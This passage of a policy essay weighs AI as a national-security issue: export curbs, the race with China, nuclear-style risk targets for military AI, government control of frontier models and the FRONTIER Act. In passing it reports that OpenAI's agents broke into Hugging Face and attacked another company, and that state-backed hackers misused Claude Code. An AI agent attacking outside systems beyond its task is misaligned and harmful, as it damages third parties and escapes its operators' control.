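American officials could reply that keeping a hacking tool from criminals justifies a few weeks of inconvenience abroad, and that customers will come back because American models are better. The second point is getting weaker. Open models have narrowed the gap sharply, according to RUSI's commentary, and some come close to the best closed models on hacking tests, though not yet at the most difficult kinds of exploitation. If foreign users switch to models they can download, Washington also loses the ability to withdraw those models or monitor their misuse, so a restriction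 meant to improve security could reduce it.

### Does racing make a country safer?

Fear of a rival can also lead a government to drop safeguards. Abiri gives the example of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters of the ban warned that America would lose the AI race to China without it. The ban never became law.

Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it. For deregulation to do so, a lead in AI would have to last, safety rules would have to slow developers substantially, and the time saved would have to benefit security more than the lost safeguards would have.

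He doubts that a lead can last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. This is persuasive evidence against a permanent lead, but it doesn't settle what to do. If America were only three months ahead, a supporter of racing could argue that a six-month safety review would lose the lead entirely. Even a short lead can be useful. Anthropic's gave its partners time to repair their software before other companies had models like Mythos.

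Abiri compares AI rules to environmental standards, which he says "created Tesla and BYD" rather than killing the car industry. He also cites a review of economic research that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The comparison is imperfect, because all carmakers selling in a country face the same standards, whereas a Chinese laboratory building models for the Chinese state can ignore American law. Some safeguards are also expensive, such as the extra monitoring that OpenAI added in 2026.

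Abiri's best argument is that deregulating makes a country more vulnerable to its own technology, because it leaves the country without tests for dangerous abilities or screening of DNA orders. He goes too far in saying that deregulation "puts bioweapon capabilities in everyone's hands", which the laboratory trials so far don't support. The Hugging Face break-in is a better example, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company with no foreign enemy involved.

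American policy in June 2026 only partly fits Abiri's account. Within ten days, the administration invited developers to submit models for testing, told the armed forces to adopt AI faster and forced two models off the market. It was tightening control because it feared misuse, while also hurrying adoption because it feared falling behind.

#### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), the best-known case for racing, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and far surpass humans soon afterwards. He thought this would give whoever got there first a decisive military advantage. He wrote that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to China, and he expected the US government to end up running the effort itself. He did not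 argue for weaker safeguards, and he wanted a comfortable lead partly for safety, because a country that was well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage.

Gideon Futerman replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), using securitisation theory to argue that presenting AI as a threat to one nation, when it may threaten everyone, encourages a race and makes cooperation harder.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on leaders racing for years, then slowing down and using up their lead when scientists advise it. Leaders who believe that coming second means defeat would find that very difficult, especially if they couldn't tell how close their rival was. Futerman's preference for cooperation has a similar weakness because it depends on a willing rival, and Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on little beyond declarations.

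### How safe is safe enough for military AI?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think the idea of an arms race is already lowering standards inside the armed forces. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they compare AI with nuclear power. Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to kill people, but how much risk to accept is a political choice. Khlaaf and West argue that the public and its representatives should make that choice, but that AI companies are making it instead.

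Their main authority is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed that a plant should expose a person to a risk of death of at most 10^-4 a year, or 100 deaths per million people, which is about the risk people accept in daily life. He proposed that designers aim for 10^-8 to allow for errors in their estimates. Starr's abstract also gives this target as 0.1 deaths per million, but 10^-8 is 0.01 per million. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also read the target as 10^-8.

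Khlaaf and West find no comparable figures in the AI companies' frameworks, though the companies use the same vocabulary. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. An earlier Google DeepMind framework used safety cases to help set a target for its safeguards. Khlaaf and West object that a safety case should show that a system meets a target, not help set the target. An officer who sees the familiar term could wrongly assume that a model has passed the usual military checks.

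They also object to general benchmarks, because a model that is good at puzzles may be bad at identifying targets. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular design against particular requirements. One Israeli algorithm used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

The older approach is demanding. At the strictest level of the standard scale for safety-critical equipment, a system may fail at most once in 10,000 uses. Software that was right 99% of the time would fail about 100 times in that many uses.

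#### What the nuclear precedent supports

The nuclear history is messier than Khlaaf and West suggest. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts that regulators approved plants for decades without directly addressing how safe was safe enough. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" but didn't define it, and the commission adopted numerical goals only in the 1980s, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found that they often differed by orders of magnitude, even though the reasons behind them were equally plausible.

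Starr wasn't a neutral adviser either. By 1981 he was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, and he wanted safety policy to rely heavily on companies' financial interest in avoiding accidents. Experts with industry ties proposed acceptable levels of risk then, and they still do.

But the commission then consulted the public on how much risk a nuclear plant could acceptably add, which governments haven't done for frontier AI. It held workshops with industry, universities and public-interest groups, published a draft and asked for comments. Under one of its 1983 goals, a plant's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If other accidents killed 500 people per million each year, the plant could add half a death per million.

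The commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of these goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. That limits the comparison with AI. A military can measure how often a targeting system mistakes a bus for a tank, but not how often a hostile state will try to misuse a chatbot. Khlaaf and West's argument is therefore strong on unreliable military AI and much weaker on deliberate attacks. In 2025 they also dismissed fears about what models might do by themselves as speculative, a position that became harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in.

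The Pentagon tells such critics that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect systems. That may be true of some systems, but the Pentagon can't know which without measuring how often they fail.

### The case for treating AI as a security matter

Some of the dangers are ordinary security threats. Anthropic believed that a state had sponsored the hackers who used Claude Code in 2025. A company can close the attackers' accounts, but it can't arrest them, sanction their government or threaten it with retaliation. It would also struggle to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service without help from its own country's.

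Governments also know things besides nuclear secrets that companies don't. An intelligence agency may learn from a source it can't reveal which power grid an enemy plans to attack. Officials can also act within days, while Congress often takes years to pass a law, which may be too late to stop criminals from copying a dangerous model.

Access to these models was not open to public debate before the government stepped in, either. Anthropic decided privately who could use Mythos Preview, and voters cannot remove its leaders for making such decisions badly, as they can a government.

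Leicht adds in *Locked Down* that companies can rarely give security officials the assurances they want. If an official asks whether a rival could copy a model by questioning it through a public service, the company can say only that it would take time. If the official asks about jailbreaks, the company can say only that there probably won't be many. If the model is open, the company can't promise that the safeguards will stay in place. Officials whose job is to prevent disasters will find these answers inadequate.

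### Dividing control

Leicht concludes that tighter security control is coming whether or not people like it. States have always taken control of technologies that could challenge their monopoly on force, such as tanks and missiles. They failed to control encryption in the 1990s because it was too hard to contain, but frontier AI depends on advanced chips, huge data centres and nervous investors, all of which governments can reach.

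He worries most about how long such control could last. A government with the best AI could use it to monitor everyone else's chips and software, and so stay ahead. He also expects officials to gain power without announcing it. Once the NSA sees every major model first, it can delay a release simply by testing for longer.

Leicht's prediction is less certain than he suggests, since Anthropic got its models back in under three weeks. He replies that officials usually retreat from their most extreme measures but keep some measures in place, and the secret testing framework supports this view.

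Leicht would respond by spreading power more widely. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, because Congress can oversee them more easily than it can oversee intelligence agencies. Once the important information is classified, intelligence officials can argue that only they are qualified to decide, and nobody outside can check. Leicht also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, and suggests a body to investigate AI incidents, similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but doesn't regulate airlines.

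He wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, even if a better one would take longer. He cites the PATRIOT Act as a warning. Congress passed it in a hurry after the September 2001 attacks, and it expanded the executive's powers.

Outside evaluators are the last part of Leicht's plan. If they are better at testing models than the NSA is, the government has less reason to do everything itself. Outside evaluation works for investigations like the one METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI, but less well for tests that depend on nuclear secrets. Leicht concedes that none of this would stop a government determined to take control, but he thinks many officials don't want the job and would welcome an alternative.

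### The FRONTIER Act

Leicht prefers the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a developer's duties would depend on its size. They would include managing catastrophic risks, reporting serious incidents and publishing model cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

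The largest developers would also face continuing assessments by "independent verification organizations", private bodies licensed by the government. These would judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes this approach because Congress wouldn't have to legislate technical standards that soon go out of date. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of verification, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice.

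According to a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the bill would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override new state requirements that AI developers be transparent about risks, undergo audits and report incidents, but leave states free to protect consumers and children.

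This plan would answer several of Hurel's complaints. Companies and the public could read the standard that developers must meet, and a civilian department and outside experts would enforce it. But the emergency power would go to the department that issued the June directive. Unless Congress also limited the use of export law against AI models, officials could still send another letter like that one. Overriding state laws would also remove a check on the federal government, which conflicts with the plan's aim of spreading power.

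An earlier draft drew criticism from both sides in June. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI has since endorsed the bill.

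Leicht had urged Congress not to wait until after the November midterms, arguing that officials would keep extending their control in the meantime. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached a vote of the full House.
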